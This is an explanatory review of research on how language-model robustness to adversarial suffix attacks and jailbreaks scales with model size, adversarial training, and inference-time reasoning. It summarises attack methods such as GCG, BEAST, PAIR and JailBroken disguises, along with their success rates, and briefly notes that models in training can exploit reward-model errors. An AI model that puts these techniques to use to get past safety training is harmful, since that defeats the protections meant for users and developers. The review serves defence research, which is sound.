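Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two model families. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 is newer and was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens; they used its models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of one task.

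Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks. Two used ordinary text and involved deciding whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive. Two used human judgements of chatbot replies, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. The last two were artificial and involved checking whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another. The seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5's chat models refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging their answers.

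All three attacks added a short string to the end of the text. The simplest tried random strings of ten tokens until one worked. The strongest, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), improved ten tokens step by step using gradients. The third, BEAST, built up a string of 25 tokens one at a time and needed no gradients. Howe and colleagues counted a success only when the model had classified the text correctly before the attack, so

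$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam, and its effect on helpfulness was unclear.

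These differences don't simply reflect ability, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of clean emails correctly. The helpfulness and harmlessness results are harder to interpret because clean accuracy on those tasks was only about 60% to 70%, and an attack may easily change the answers of a model that is barely better than guessing.

The chat models did become steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more. That explanation fits their adversarial training results, but the task may also matter, because refusing a request is different from classifying an email.

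*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists similar conflicts in earlier work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training forbids. One study found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another found that among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. In a third, larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

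### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training texts, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%. After more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

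Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute on a larger model that the total compute was higher. Models that were more robust at the start stayed more robust during training, but the gap didn't widen.

Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on images has often lowered clean accuracy. One likely reason is that the attacker could only add a string at the end of the text. A classifier can learn to ignore that string and still use everything useful in the email, while an image classifier may have to ignore faint patterns that help it on clean images.

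The models may have learned little more than that. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's string to a point 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when they moved the string to the beginning, though they ran that test only once per model.

Robustness carried over better to BEAST, a weaker attack in the same position, which models of all sizes resisted after training against GCG. Training against random strings gave less protection against GCG. It cut the attack success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by even less for large models.

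### Attacker against defender

Both sides can spend more compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute it took to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute for adversarial training would multiply the compute needed for the attack by only 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than enough to offset the extra training. Every model size studied had a slope below 1, so attackers gain when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

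However, larger models started with an advantage. As size increased, attacks took more compute against models given the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it, though the largest models they tested were small by current standards.

The slope also doesn't account for how often each side has to use compute. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute per email succeeded half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut this to under 10%. The defender therefore used as much compute as attacking ten emails at that strength, and the protection applied to every later email. Attackers can reduce this disadvantage by reusing a string that works on many texts.

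### Defence compute and model size

In October 2026, Canale reanalysed the public data from this study to find how the cost of defence grows with model size. The analysis covers eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers. For each one, Canale found the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, before GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next check. The test attack ran for 128 steps, and accuracy on clean text had to stay within two points of its starting value. Canale then fitted

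$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. All Pythia models had the same amount of pretraining text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to $N$. The exponent therefore also describes how defence compute grows with pretraining compute. If $\alpha$ is below 1, defence takes a shrinking share of the total as models grow.

| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | 95% interval | Defence compute when pretraining compute rises tenfold |
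|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times as much |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times as much |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times as much |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times as much |

For example, pretraining a Pythia model with 260 million parameters takes about $4.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter and token. The fit implies that defending it on the spam task takes about 0.075% of that, or $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. A model ten times as large takes $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs to pretrain and about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ to defend. Defence then takes four times as much compute, but only 0.03% as much as pretraining.

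This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more compute and fewer examples. Canale found that the number of examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 62% fewer. Each example takes roughly ten times as much compute to process, so the total compute is about four times as large.

The result would be different for a developer who also adds pretraining text. Under the common rule of splitting extra compute evenly between model size and text, ten times the compute makes the model only 3.2 times as large. Defence compute on the spam task would then double, if the extra text doesn't affect robustness. The Pythia models can't be used to test that assumption, because they were all pretrained on the same text.

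A small exponent is good here, but the exponent of 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues found for images is bad because it means robust accuracy rises slowly with training compute.

There are good reasons to think the true exponents are higher. To keep the experiment's compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. The attack used in training also grew stronger more slowly for small models. Canale acknowledges that this probably inflated the compute needed to defend small models and so made the growth look slower. The four smallest models were trained identically, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. There was also weak evidence that the compute needed rises faster at larger sizes.

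The exponents also apply to only one kind of attack. When the models trained against random strings instead of GCG, no amount of training compute brought GCG's success rate below 15% on any model, so none reached the 10% target.

### Jailbreaks measured in compute

An attack that succeeds after one quick attempt is more dangerous than one that takes days of computation, but a success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (June 2026) therefore counted the FLOPs behind each jailbreak. They tested three Qwen2.5 chat models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts per request. Among the attacks, GCG used gradients, and PAIR had another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken, which needed the least computation, put the request into one of eight ready-made disguises.

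The table gives the average compute (in trillions of FLOPs) per request needed to reach a 50% success rate, and the success rate after ten attempts.

| Model size | GCG, compute | GCG, success | PAIR, compute | PAIR, success | JailBroken, compute | JailBroken, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
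| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG, a gradient-based attack, took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, and its success rate was 26 percentage points lower. The two less compute-intensive attacks, which don't use gradients, took only 2.5 and 2.8 times as much and still succeeded almost every time. The larger model therefore does little to hinder an attacker who is willing to use them.

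Most of the twentyfold increase comes from the size of the target model, because the compute for each GCG step is roughly proportional to that size and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. The extra steps needed to attack the larger model account for only a factor of about 1.3. The attack also stopped after ten steps, compared with 128 in Howe and colleagues' tests, so a longer attack would probably succeed on more than 73% of requests.

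Attackers can save some computation by optimising the attack on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and these strings succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Optimising on the small model beyond the first few steps did not help further.

Training mattered at least as much as size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. The JailBroken attack succeeded on 100% of requests with the base model and 50% after the developers fine-tuned it on example answers. Two further stages, which taught the model to produce preferred and verifiably correct answers, raised the success rate to 67% and then 90%. Extra safety training of another model, Qwen3-4B, cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues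 suggest that Qwen3-4B had trained on attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

### Reward models

A reward model scores another language model's answers, usually during that model's training. The model being trained learns whatever raises its score, so it can end up exploiting the reward model's errors much as an attacker would. The reward model's robustness therefore matters even if no outsider attacks the system.

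In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they knew, none had been adversarially trained. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. One attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer to see whether its score rises, and this succeeded more often as model size increased. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that robustness doesn't always increase with size.

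Tamber and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once. Each test attack had up to 512 rounds of edits to raise a bad answer's score above a good answer's.

| Training | Random typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-looking swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
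| Against inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training nearly eliminated successful sentence insertion and raised the average number of rounds needed for a successful gradient-guided attack from about 94 with ordinary training to 272. The training barely helped against swaps that a language model had chosen to fit the surrounding text. The reward model's average score on ordinary benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9, and similar training slightly improved the search models in the same study.

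Tamber and colleagues also trained chat models with 8 billion parameters, using either the ordinary or the more robust reward model. An AI judge slightly preferred the answers from models trained with the more robust one, by about 46% to 42%, with the rest tied.

### A theory of in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give a theoretical argument that larger models should be more robust in in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The adversary changes the probability distribution over the tasks the model meets. The size of that change, $\rho$, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

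The theorem bounds the worst-case error $R_\rho$ by

$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $R_0$ is the error without an adversary, $d$ the number of values in each input, $n$ the number of examples in the prompt, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Capacity enters through $m$, the width of each attention head, a part of the network that compares tokens with each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the change a model can tolerate grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so heads four times as wide would tolerate twice the change.

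This bound doesn't support that conclusion for all sizes, because its third term doesn't depend on $m$. If the error may rise by at most $\varepsilon$, the third term alone limits the guaranteed tolerance to $\rho \le (\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/C_2)^{1/2}$, however wide the heads are. The square-root rule therefore applies only while the second term is larger than the third.

The proof also depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the model has a single layer with linear attention, which is much simpler than the attention in real language models, and that training has found the best possible weights. Every task is a linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. Under these conditions the model behaves exactly like ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which makes the proof possible.

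Even if the rule carried over to real models, it would predict little benefit from ordinary scaling. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, but their heads were only 64 to 128 wide. Doubling the width would increase the tolerated change by about 41%. To explain differences between models with equally wide heads, they suggest multiplying the width by the number of layers, but they haven't proved this.

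For the real models, they mislabeled some of the examples in the prompt and recorded what share could be wrong before accuracy fell below 70%. With eight examples, the reported share for Qwen2.5 rose from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59% at 3 billion. They flipped at most half the labels, so the 59% figure seems to be an extrapolation. A model that stays accurate when half its examples are wrong can't be learning much from them. It may already be able to answer without them, which is a useful form of robustness but not the one in the theorem.

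With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy without any wrong labels was the best predictor across all 21 models, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Compute spent while answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning improves robustness in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero. Extra reasoning didn't help in some important cases, and the researchers also found new attacks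 that target the reasoning itself.

This would be an attractive defence because it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. Like purification, though, it requires extra computation for every input.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled how long models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 reasoned, and found that more reasoning can make smaller open models more robust too. But they point out that the earlier result assumed attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

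If each reasoning step has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one step does is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. A refusal at the end doesn't help if the attacker has already read the harmful step. Hiding the steps only partly solves the problem, because attackers may extract them, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can do harm before it gives its final answer.

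*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps only if the attacked input still resembles the model's training data. Reasoning can help a model follow an instruction to ignore suspicious content, but only if the model can still interpret the input. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from longer reasoning.

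The paper tested this on several kinds of attack, including gradient attacks on images in which the attacker has full access to the model. Less robust models also began to benefit from extra compute when the perturbation budget was smaller, as the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but can't replace it.

### Purifying text

The closest equivalent to purification is to have a second language model paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the main model. The paraphrase should keep the prompt's meaning and drop any nonsense string an attacker has added. Retokenization instead splits the same text into different tokens, which disrupts a string that relies on exact ones. Howe and colleagues name both as possible defences but didn't test them.

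DiffPure works on images because its noise is much larger than the perturbation yet leaves the main content visible. Text has no such difference in scale. Suppose a purifier replaces each token at random with 10% probability, and a ten-token attack works only if every token survives. The attack still succeeds 35% of the time, while a legitimate 200-token prompt loses about 20 tokens. Raising the probability to 20% cuts the attack's success rate to 11% but replaces about 40 of the prompt's tokens. A good language model could restore many of the lost words, but it would have to guess names, numbers and passwords.

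Paraphrasing avoids random damage, but it can remove only what doesn't look like part of the message. PixelDefend relied on attacked images being improbable, an assumption that is weak for text. BEAST picks from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, and in a small check by Howe and colleagues it got past a filter designed to catch improbable text. The natural-looking swaps in Tamber and colleagues' tests often produced readable sentences. A harmful request inside a fictional story is also ordinary language, so a faithful paraphrase would preserve it.

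Tamber and colleagues trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. For the reward model, this lowered the success rate of gradient-guided swaps only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.0%. The model still read the attacked text itself, so this didn't test purification. Paraphrasing the input before the model reads it could work better against nonsense strings.

A convincing test would let the attacker optimise a prompt through the paraphraser and the main model together, as in the stronger tests of DiffPure. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that near-zero attack success rates were reported for several language-model defences tested against fixed sets of attacks, or against weak attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. They cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, with success rates above 90%.
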